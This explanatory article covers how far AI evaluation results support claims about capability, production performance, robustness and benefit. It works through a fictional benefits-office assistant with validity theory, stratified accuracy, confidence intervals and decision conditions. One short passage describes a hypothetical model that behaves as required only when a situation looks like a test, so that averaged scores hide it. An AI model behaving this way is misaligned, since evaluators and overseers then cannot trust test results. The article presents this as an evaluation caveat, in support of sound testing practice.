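# Scoping claims from AI evaluations: capability, production performance, robustness and benefit

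## What an evaluation measures and what a claim adds

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an artificial intelligence system a set of tasks, scores its responses and reports the result, usually as a percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a product, and companies, government agencies and newspapers use them to judge what the product can do. The result describes only how one version of one system did on one set of tasks, but people often cite it as evidence of more, such as that the system is ready for public use or that it will save an office money. A claim is a statement that someone uses an evaluation result to support. Scoping a claim means working out whether the result supports it, under which conditions, and what further evidence it would need.

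A claim can go beyond what a result supports even when the evaluator has done everything properly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that an organisation can measure something consistently and report it accurately, but still have data that don't support its conclusion, because nobody has defined or checked the assumptions connecting the data to the conclusion.

### Models, systems and tests

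A model is a trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. People rarely use a model on its own. They use a deployed system, which combines the model with its standing instructions, the documents it can search, filters that block some requests, a window to type into and the servers that run it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examines the whole system in its ARIA testing programme, and NIST (2025) calls this system an "application". A good result for a model is some evidence about the systems that contain it, but a faulty document search or an overly strict filter can lead to bad answers even when the model is excellent.

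A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each question or problem in it is a test item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The score summarises the trials, most simply as the share of correct answers. The definitions of item and trial come from *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The second usage is more convenient because it keeps a separate word for the wider work of testing.

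Much of that work goes into the scaffold (some sources call it a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. An evaluation tests a specific configuration, which consists of the scaffold, the model version, the settings, the tools, the safeguards and the company serving the model.

Changing the configuration can change the score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal scaffold that is the same for every developer's model. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working-out the model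 does before it acts, had a large effect with the first scaffold, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly any with the second, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both of Astra's scores are sound. ARC Prize treats one as a measure of how models compare on equal terms and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A reader who sees only "Astra scored 99.9%" cannot tell which of these the figure measures.

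Some configuration changes are much harder to notice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of compression, software bugs or altered settings, and that an evaluator may not detect this from the total score.

### A benefits office tests an assistant

Suppose a city benefits office plans to give its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about who qualifies for which payments. Before deployment, the office asks it 1,000 written questions and marks each answer right or wrong against a key. Some questions are simple and depend on one rule, such as the income limit for a household of three, while complex questions depend on how several rules interact, as when some members of a household are citizens and others are not. All are questions a caseworker might ask. The test doesn't include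 attempts to trick the assistant or measure how long staff take to do their work.

| Questions | Number asked | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, in English | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Complex, in English | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Simple, in Spanish | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Complex, in Spanish | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 88.5% |

The office, the assistant and every figure in the table are fictional, but the setting is realistic. Nava, a US company that works on public services, has piloted a chatbot that retrieves programme rules for benefits caseworkers and explains them in plain language. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* announces a similar tool for food benefits.

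Each of the first four rows of the table is a stratum, a defined group of test items whose results the evaluator reports separately. The overall figure is an average of the four strata, weighted by their share of the questions:

0.50 × 96% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

The office chose those weights when it wrote the test. If it had written 250 questions of each type, the assistant would have scored about 80% with the same accuracy on each type. The single figure also doesn't show the gap in accuracy between the first row and the fourth, where the assistant got two in five questions wrong.

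Tests in this field suggest that such divisions are worth making. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot benchmark of 30 questions about SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. The models he tried generally did well on basic income limits and standard deductions. They struggled with recent changes in the law, rules that differ from state to state, and cases such as families of mixed immigration status. Thirty questions put to small models are too few to establish a success rate for any of these groups, but an evaluator can use the results to decide where to draw the lines between strata.

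### From an observation to a claim

"The assistant answered 88.5% of these 1,000 questions correctly" is an observation. It describes a past result, so it stays true even if the assistant later performs differently. To be complete, it needs the details that NIST (2026) has committed to publishing with each result from a new testing service: the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. If the assistant is built from several parts, the rest of its configuration is needed too.

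The claim "The assistant answers benefit questions reliably" covers questions that nobody has asked yet, from staff who may word them badly or leave out relevant facts. It also contains a standard, since "reliably" implies that an error in roughly one answer out of nine is acceptable for this work. To get from the observation to the claim, the office needs at least three premises: that future questions will resemble the test questions, that staff will use the same configuration the office tested, and that the error rate is low enough for decisions about people's income. All three may be true, but the office cannot verify them from the 885 correct answers.

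Even extending a result from the test questions to similar questions adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a statistical publication of February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator may estimate both from the same answers and get nearly the same percentage, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions might have been harder or easier. NIST compared the two measures using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and observed that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, an evaluator can conclude that one model is better on the test questions, but not that it would be better on similar ones.

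Generalized accuracy still concerns only questions *similar* to those in the test. The office must establish by other means whether a caseworker's hurried, half-typed query counts as similar. Measurement specialists define the validity of a score's interpretation as how strongly evidence and theory support it for a given use.

### Four claims

A capability claim is a claim that a system can do certain tasks under stated conditions. A dictation program that correctly transcribes a paragraph read aloud in a quiet room has shown a capability.

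A claim of production performance is that the deployed system does well on the requests it actually receives, counting slow, cut-off and failed responses. A ticket website may work perfectly on an ordinary day but stall when tickets for a popular concert go on sale.

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as required when someone tries to make it fail. For example, spammers routinely reword their messages until some get past spam filters.

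Claiming a realised benefit means claiming that an outcome people care about is better than it would have been without the system. For example, a navigation app with flawless directions saves no time for a driver who already knew the fastest route.

The office's test directly measures only the first claim, though it gives some evidence about the others. A system that cannot answer a question in a quiet test is unlikely to answer it on a busy morning, so a poor score can count against claims of production performance or benefit, but a good score does not establish them. Evaluators have separate methods for the other claims. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It excludes red-teaming, in which testers probe a system for weaknesses as an attacker would, and human uplift studies,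 which measure whether people do a task better with AI than without it. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the ARIA programme combines model testing with red-teaming and field tests in which people use the system in realistic situations.

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about real-world performance or downstream effects. This seems right for general-purpose benchmarks. A test built from an office's own past cases should better predict performance on its future cases, but it still wouldn't measure resistance to attacks or time saved.

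### Who relies on the claims

Buyers need to know how a product will perform when they use it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, and cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

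Developers use test results to decide whether a model is fit for release, and regulators use them to decide what to require or forbid. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the test conditions. Policymakers often have less evidence than this. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, warns that companies test narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning", and that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on such claims.

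Journalists often report evaluation figures to the public without the configuration. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two results came from different scaffolds. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain.

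An unsupported figure can also bring legal trouble. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, about as accurate as a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, but marketed it to people who wanted to check all kinds of online content. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

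### The draft press release

The invented benefits office has drafted a press release that describes its assistant as "88.5% accurate, secure and time-saving". Stanford HAI recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The office tested the accuracy of written answers to 1,000 honest questions, so it needs at least eight more premises to support the description in its draft.

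For "88.5% accurate":

1. The answer key is right, and an answer that matches it contains what a caseworker needs.
2. The questions that staff will ask resemble the test questions, and come in about the same proportions of simple and complex, English and Spanish.
3. One figure is a fair description for everyone, including the Spanish-speaking applicants whose complex questions the assistant got wrong 40% of the time.
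4. The assistant will keep the configuration that the office tested, through updates to the model and changes to the rules it searches.
5. Answers will arrive complete and in time when the whole office is using the assistant at once.

For "secure":

6. An assistant that handles honest questions well will also withstand someone who sets out to mislead it or to extract another applicant's details. The test contained no such attempt, so the office has no data on this at all.

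For "time-saving":

7. Staff will recognise a correct answer, trust it enough to act on it, and catch the wrong ones.
8. Staff will finish their work sooner than they would have without the assistant, even after the time they spend checking its answers and repairing its mistakes.

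## When a test result supports a claim

The draft press release depends on eight premises, and the office needs different evidence for each. A longer test would help with only some of them. Researchers in education and psychology have argued for about a century over when a score justifies a conclusion, and evaluators of AI systems have begun to use their answers.

### Validity belongs to a reading of a score

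Under the US professional standards for testing, validity applies to an interpretation of a score for a given use, so nobody can certify a test as valid for every interpretation and use. For example, the assistant's 85% on complex English questions is good evidence that it usually answers such questions correctly in writing, but weak evidence that a caseworker who reads those answers will decide complex cases correctly. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for AI evaluation on this idea.

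Some specialists disagree with the standard definition. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if and only if it measures the attribute its designers intended, meaning that differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. On this view, a thermometer is valid because heat moves the mercury, whatever people do with the reading. Other critics say that the standard definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that designers build a test for a particular context, so researchers must check that it is adequate for that purpose.

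The use-based definition seems more practical for AI evaluation. A wall thermometer may measure air temperature perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether the swimming pool is warm enough. Buyers and regulators often have the same problem, because they use a benchmark for a decision that its designers never considered.

### What is claimed, what was tested and what links them

Salaudeen and colleagues consider an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. From this result, one person concludes that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. To judge either claim, an evaluator compares it with the test, as Stanford HAI recommends, and looks for evidence that links the two.

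The claim may concern a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct, which an evaluator can measure only indirectly. Accuracy on a given textbook's questions is a criterion, because an evaluator can give the system the questions and count the correct answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, so an evaluator has to choose tasks to represent it, and other people may reasonably choose different ones.

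A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured. Someone who claims only that the system solves Olympiad problems has measured this directly, and mainly has to show that the sample was representative and that the result holds outside the test. A claim about textbook algebra also needs evidence that Olympiad scores predict textbook scores. A researcher could get this evidence by giving both sets of problems to many systems, without any theory of mathematical ability. Without such a comparison, the researcher has to rely on the construct of mathematical reasoning, and support both the claim that Olympiad success shows it and the claim that it produces correct textbook answers.

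The benefits office can often avoid constructs by stating a criterion instead. It has data on whether the assistant "answers written questions about eligibility correctly", so it can make that claim directly. If it wrote that the assistant "understands benefits law", it would have to defend a claim about understanding that it doesn't need to make.

Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the framework to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Subject experts scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with full web access and more than half an hour per question. This gap is good evidence that the questions demand specialist knowledge. A high score therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those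 three sciences. It gives less support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives the least support to a claim about general reasoning, although Anthropic presented GPQA as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning" in 2024.

### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence for a claim into five kinds of validity. The claim that a system can reason in general because it solves Olympiad problems has weaknesses on all five.

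Content validity is the extent to which the test items cover what the claim is about. Olympiad problems cover mathematical problem-solving, but human reasoning also includes common sense, adapting to new circumstances and monitoring one's own thinking. Coverage can be poor even within mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a US school competition that bans calculators. The competition's problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers.

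A test has criterion validity when its results agree with an outcome or standard that people already trust. Predictive validity is agreement with a later outcome, measured separately, as when US colleges use SAT scores to forecast students' grades. Concurrent validity is agreement with an established test that the same subjects take under the same conditions. For the Olympiad claim, a researcher could check whether the systems that solve more Olympiad problems also do better on tests of common sense. Predictive validity also covers whether benchmark rankings predict results in production.

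Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the intended ability and nothing else. Researchers look for three signs of it. The pattern of scores should match the components the ability is thought to have (structural validity), and the scores should correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). A system might do well on Olympiad problems because it had memorised similar ones, and researchers could not tell from the score alone whether it had used memory or reasoning.

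Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for these signs in existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight with saturated or unreliable scores, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A single underlying ability also predicted models' answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate abilities did.

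These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge tests measure the same thing, because the larger models in the study may have done better at everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for such a general factor in the models' scores. But someone who cites a reasoning benchmark as evidence of reasoning in particular has to rule this explanation out.

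Desai and colleagues give more specific evidence against one benchmark, BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, companies often publish this accuracy figure as their only bias result for a new model.

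Benchmark designers often give no evidence on such questions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers articles up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better.

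The external validity of the Olympiad claim, or whether the result holds outside the test conditions, is also in doubt. A system that solves Olympiad problems in the contest's style may do worse on the same mathematics in a different format.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on an interpretation of a test score. If people treat Olympiad results as a measure of reasoning, developers may neglect skills that the contest leaves out, and employers may replace staff with a system that cannot do their work. Borsboom's definition of validity excludes such effects, but even on his view an employer would have to consider them before replacing staff.

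### When evidence settles a decision

People usually want to know whether a claim is true because they have a decision to make. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, preprint, May 2026) states an exact condition under which test results settle a decision.

Let S be the set of systems that the evaluator might be dealing with, Z the set of possible test results and A the set of possible actions. The evidence E maps each system to its results, so E(s) is what the evaluator sees after testing system s. The decision D maps each system to the action that would be right for it, given everything that is true of it. The evidence settles the decision if there is a rule φ, from results to actions, such that

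D = φ∘E, which means D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s in S.

Someone who sees only the results can always choose the right action if and only if no two systems with the same results need different actions. In that case, mathematicians say that D factors through E.

1. Suppose that the rule φ exists, and take any two systems s₁ and s₂ with the same results, so that E(s₁) = E(s₂). Then D(s₁) = φ(E(s₁)) = φ(E(s₂)) = D(s₂), so both need the same action.
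2. Now suppose instead that systems with the same results always need the same action. For each result z that occurs, pick any system that has it and let φ(z) be the right action for that system. It doesn't matter which system one picks, because all the others with result z need the same action. So φ(E(s)) = D(s) for every system, and φ is the required rule.

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two assistants, North and South. They use the same model and documents, and they give identical answers to all 1,000 test questions, 885 of them correct. North's servers can handle the whole office at once, but South's can't, so its answers stall or break off halfway on Monday mornings. The office should roll out North and hold back South, so D(North) and D(South) differ. But E(North) = E(South), so any rule φ that uses only the test results must give the same recommendation for both.

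More analysis of the same answers will not help. Any statistic T that the office calculates from its results is T = h∘E for some calculation h. North and South have the same results, so T(North) = h(E(North)) = h(E(South)) = T(South). The office would get the same output for both assistants even if it added a confidence interval, weighted the strata differently or had an expert study every wrong answer. In general, if a rule ψ could pick the right action from T, so that D = ψ∘T, then D = ψ∘h∘E. The rule ψ∘h would then pick the right action from the results, but the office has already found that no rule can do this.

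This argument applies only to calculations that use E alone. If the testing software also recorded how long each answer took, those times are further evidence, even though they come from the same test. The office could also run a load test, U, and judge each assistant on the pair (E, U). North and South would then have different results.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about configurations. For any deployment that passes a finite set of output tests, another deployment with at least one different component would get the same verdicts. If the two also behave identically on every input, no number of further questions will distinguish them. An inspector could still tell them apart by comparing digital fingerprints of their components with those the provider declared. A changed fingerprint would show that the office was no longer using the configuration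 it had tested, but not that the answers had become worse.

Evaluators sometimes collect the evidence they need and then obscure it by averaging. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes two hypothetical models. One always behaves as required when the situation looks like a test and never does when it looks like real use. The other behaves as required half the time in both situations. If an evaluator samples both situations equally, each model averages 50%. An evaluator who has kept the results for each situation can still recover the difference, but this isn't possible if one of the situations was never tested.

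### How often published evidence leaves a decision open

Mansouri and Arai first tested their condition in a simulation. They described each candidate by eight numbers and took four benchmark measurements, which carried only three independent pieces of information. They then used conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each prediction and sets its width from past errors so that about 95% of the ranges contain the true value. The ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a different response, on which the deployment decision depended. That second figure rose to 94.42% when they set the widths using data on the deployment response itself, because the method's guarantee applied only to the quantity used to calibrate it.

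Even when the benchmark measurements had no error, the share of candidates for which the evidence settled the decision fell from 100% to 45.4% as the researchers increased the part of the deployment response that the benchmark could not detect. They chose the size of that part, so these figures show how badly a good benchmark result can mislead but don't estimate how often this happens.

Mansouri and Arai also audited public datasets. In each, they grouped cases with the same benchmark evidence and called a group mixed if its members needed different actions. They also divided the error of the best rule that uses only the benchmark evidence by the error of always choosing the more common action. A ratio of 0 means that the evidence determines the right action in every case, and a ratio of 1 means that using the evidence does not reduce the error.

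| Benchmark evidence | What the decision depended on | Cases in mixed groups | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's results on clean images of handwritten digits | Whether it is also right on corrupted images | 22.7% | 0.65 |
| Compound's results on seven hormone-receptor tests (Tox21) | Its result on a test of cell stress | 97.9% | 0.85 |
| Quantum coherence of a material on its own | Whether it stays usable on a substrate | 23.0% | at least 0.98 |
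| Predicted formation energy (Matbench Discovery) | Whether the material is stable | 100% | 1.00 |
| Predicted formation energy (JARVIS) | Whether its band gap exceeds a threshold | 100% | 0.89 |

The preprint describes the Tox21 figure as 97.9% of evidence groups, but its formula counts the compounds in those groups. Four of the five audits use chemistry or materials data. The fifth uses small image classifiers, and none covers a language model or an assistant like the office's. The researchers also chose which measurement to treat as the benchmark and which as the decision. The audits therefore show that people can apply the condition to real data, but they do not estimate how often AI benchmarks fail to settle a deployment decision.

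The share of cases in mixed groups also depends heavily on group size. For Matbench Discovery, the main audit put about 12,800 materials in each group, and a single exception makes a group mixed. When the researchers compared each material with only its ten nearest neighbours, about a quarter of the groups were uniform. The error rate of the best rule fell only from 18.8% to 18.0%. The error rate is the more useful figure for someone who has to make a decision.

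### Deciding on incomplete evidence

The office manager might object that the condition is too strict. No test measures everything, so one can nearly always imagine a system that matches the results and still fails. Doctors and banks routinely make good decisions without ruling out every such possibility. Waiting also has a drawback, since caseworkers will keep looking up rules by hand while the office runs more tests.

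The Tox21 audit supports this objection. Although 97.9% of its compounds were in mixed groups, a rule that chose the more common outcome in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of the compounds used to check it. The error rate is low largely because one of the two outcomes is rare, but a laboratory might still find it acceptable.

Mansouri and Arai allow for this with a second version of their condition, which replaces certainty with expected loss. They ask how much the best available rule would lose on average, and how much an extra measurement would reduce that loss. The strict condition, which requires a rule to always be right, is the special case in which the expected loss is zero.

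Suppose a successful rollout is worth $10,000 to the benefits office, a rollout that fails at peak load costs $30,000, and not using the assistant costs nothing. If the chance of failure is 20%, rolling it out now is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,000 on average, so the office should go ahead if it cannot learn more. With a perfectly accurate load test, the office would roll out the assistant only if the assistant passed, which is worth 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000 on average. The test is therefore worth up to $6,000. If the chance of failure were 2%, the average would be $9,200 without the test and $9,800 with it, so the office should pay no more than $600 for the test.

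Economists call this difference the value of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as how much having the information improves an ideal decision-maker's expected result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this value can never be negative before costs, because the decision-maker can ignore the information. It is also an upper limit on how much people gain, since those who misread the evidence gain less.

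So the office can act sensibly on incomplete evidence, but it needs a figure for the chance of failure at peak load, which it cannot get from its 1,000 answers. It might estimate that chance from the supplier's record in other offices, which is new evidence, or assume a figure. The strict condition is useful here because it shows which figure the office has to find elsewhere.

An assumption can also settle a decision by excluding some of the systems that fit the results. In another simulation, Mansouri and Arai allowed an unmeasured quantity to vary over a wide range and could settle the decision for only 16.1% of candidates. When they added a constraint that linked this quantity to the benchmark result, the share rose to 97.0%, with no wrong decisions. The constraint was true because they had built it into the simulation. If the benefits office assumes that its supplier has enough server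 capacity, it should say so and check the contract, because South fits the test results as well as North does.

Whether to measure the missing response depends on what the measurement costs compared with a wrong decision. In Tox21, Mansouri and Arai compared deciding from the benchmark alone with running the stress test on every compound whose group left any doubt. Adding the stress test reduced wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027% but required testing more than 99% of the compounds. It was worthwhile only if one test cost less than 1.18% of what a wrong decision cost. In JARVIS, where the benchmark alone gave wrong decisions for 20.3% of materials, the stress test was worthwhile at up to 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. The strict condition fails in both datasets, but a laboratory would have much more reason to pay for the measurement in JARVIS.

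The office also has to choose the right measurement. In a further JARVIS experiment, an extra band-gap measurement made by a different method settled 72.0% of cases, while an extra measurement that resembled the original benchmark settled 15.1%. The band-gap measurement had a big advantage because it correlated at 0.98 with the value that determined the decision. For the office, another 1,000 written questions would make the accuracy figure more precise, but only a load test would distinguish North from South.

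Another option is to choose an action that is acceptable whichever system the office has. If five caseworkers try the assistant for a month and keep the rule book at hand, neither North nor South is likely to stall, and a caseworker who gets no answer can look it up. The existing results may justify this trial even though they do not justify a full rollout. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers agree, before looking at the evidence, on how much risk they will accept, and that they require stronger evidence where mistakes would do more harm. The same result might justify using a system for puzzle games but not for deciding which patients to treat first.

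Further testing is worthwhile only if the office can act on the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on its findings. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed its production system only three times in five months. The firm may have had too few engineers, or it may just have chosen to release changes in batches. If the benefits office has already fixed its launch date and cannot buy more server capacity, even a cheap and accurate load test would not change what the office does.

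## Capability on the task types that were tested

The benefits office's 1,000 answers are direct evidence for a capability claim, as long as the office words the claim carefully. A complete claim includes the configuration tested, the strata and how items were drawn from them, the scoring rule, the success rate, and the uncertainty in that rate. For the office's weakest stratum, it might read: "The version of the assistant we tested answers about 60% of complex Spanish questions correctly, when our staff write the questions and mark the answers against our key. We asked only 50 such questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%."

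Every part of this wording matters because the result depends on how the test was run and marked. The same model may score differently with another scaffold or provider. A stricter answer key might fail an answer that gives the right payment but the wrong deadline. If the office had used a language model for marking, that model's biases would also affect the result. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from how a particular scorer treats a particular system. A scorer that favors the assistant's style will keep favoring it however many answers are marked.

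The claim also covers only success. A low score may just mean that nobody found the right way to ask.

### How the mix of questions sets the average

The assistant's 88.5% depends on the mix of questions that the office chose for its test. Suppose a log of real requests shows a different mix: 30% simple English, 30% complex English, 20% simple Spanish and 20% complex Spanish. With these shares as the weights, the expected accuracy is

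0.30 × 96% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 28.8% + 25.5% + 16% + 12% = 82.3%.

The figure falls from 88.5% to 82.3% even though the assistant is no worse at any type of question. The main reason is that complex Spanish questions make up a fifth of the real requests but made up only a twentieth of the test.

Statisticians call this method post-stratification. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes it as estimating quality within each group, then averaging those estimates weighted by the groups' true sizes. The office should take the sizes from a log of all requests, because users mostly leave feedback when something goes wrong. The paper cites a deployed system for which the quality estimate from raw feedback was 34% and the corrected estimate was 83%.

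The mix of tasks can also change which system scores higher. A rival assistant that got 84% of every task type right would score 4.5 points below the office's assistant on the test, but 1.7 points above it on the real mix. Changing the mix doesn't always change the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. The best model scored 79.7% with all subjects weighted equally and 77.6% with extra weight on science and technology, but the models ranked in the same order.

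Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a limit on how much the gap between two models can change when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance the questions would have to move along this scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the mix a buyer cares about, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the buyer's mix by at most L × W. If the gap on the buyer's mix is larger than L × W, both mixes favour the same model. For 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined, W was at least 0.10 when measured against an even spread of difficulty. This doesn't mean those benchmarks are faulty, because an even spread is only a default for people who don't know their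 own mix.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted for a few typical uses alongside the plain average. Publishing the result for each group of tasks would be even more useful, because buyers could apply their own weights.

Reweighting assumes that the mix of questions may change but the success rate within each stratum does not. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds this assumption into its model of deployment. It could easily be false for the office, because real complex questions in Spanish may be vaguer than the ones its staff wrote. If the assistant got only 50% of those questions right, overall accuracy would fall by another two points, to 80.3%. The 82.3% figure is also calculated as if the traffic shares were exact, but the office has to estimate them, and they may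 change over the year.

### Intervals for small strata

The 82.3% also doesn't show the uncertainty from asking a limited number of questions, which is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. If the office repeated its test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For right-or-wrong answers, the Wilson interval works well. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96:

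( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For complex Spanish questions, p = 0.6 and n = 50.

1. The centre of the interval is (0.6 + 0.0384) / 1.0768 = 0.593.
2. The distance from the centre to either end is 1.96 × √(0.0048 + 0.0004) / 1.0768 = 0.131.
3. The interval runs from 0.462 to 0.724, or about 46% to 72%.

| Questions | Share of test | Share of real requests | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
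|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, in English | 50% | 30% | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Complex, in English | 30% | 30% | 85% | 81% to 89% |
| Simple, in Spanish | 15% | 20% | 80% | 73% to 86% |
| Complex, in Spanish | 5% | 20% | 60% | 46% to 72% |

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), based on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that with 100 questions its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a system gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and say that evaluators should treat each sub-task separately even when the whole benchmark is large. A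 stratum can also be too small to analyse, and the software that Arawjo (2026) describes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Combining the uncertainty from all four strata gives the 82.3% estimate a margin of about 3.3 points, or a range of roughly 79% to 86%. Complex Spanish questions were 5% of the test but account for more than two thirds of the variance in the estimate. If the office's 1,000 test questions had matched the mix of its real requests, with 200 complex questions in Spanish, the margin would have been about 2.2 points.

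The original 88.5% has a Wilson interval of about 86% to 90%, which excludes 82.3%. The interval accounts for random variation in which questions the office asked, but not for a test with the wrong mix of questions.

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the office wrote its 50 complex Spanish questions about ten imaginary households, five for each. If the assistant misunderstands a household's situation, it may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, it gets either all five right or all five wrong for every household, so the office has only ten independent results and the interval widens to between 31% and 83%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, which had language models play strategic games, found that intervals allowing for such clustering were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored it.

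### A type of question that nobody tested

Suppose that 10% of real requests come with a photographed document, such as a payslip, and that the office never tested the assistant on these requests. The other 90% keep the proportions above, so the assistant should get 82.3% of them right. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 82.3% = 74.1% if it fails on every request with a photograph, and 74.1% + 10% = 84.1% if it gets them all right. From its existing results, the office can conclude only that overall accuracy is between about 74% and 84%.

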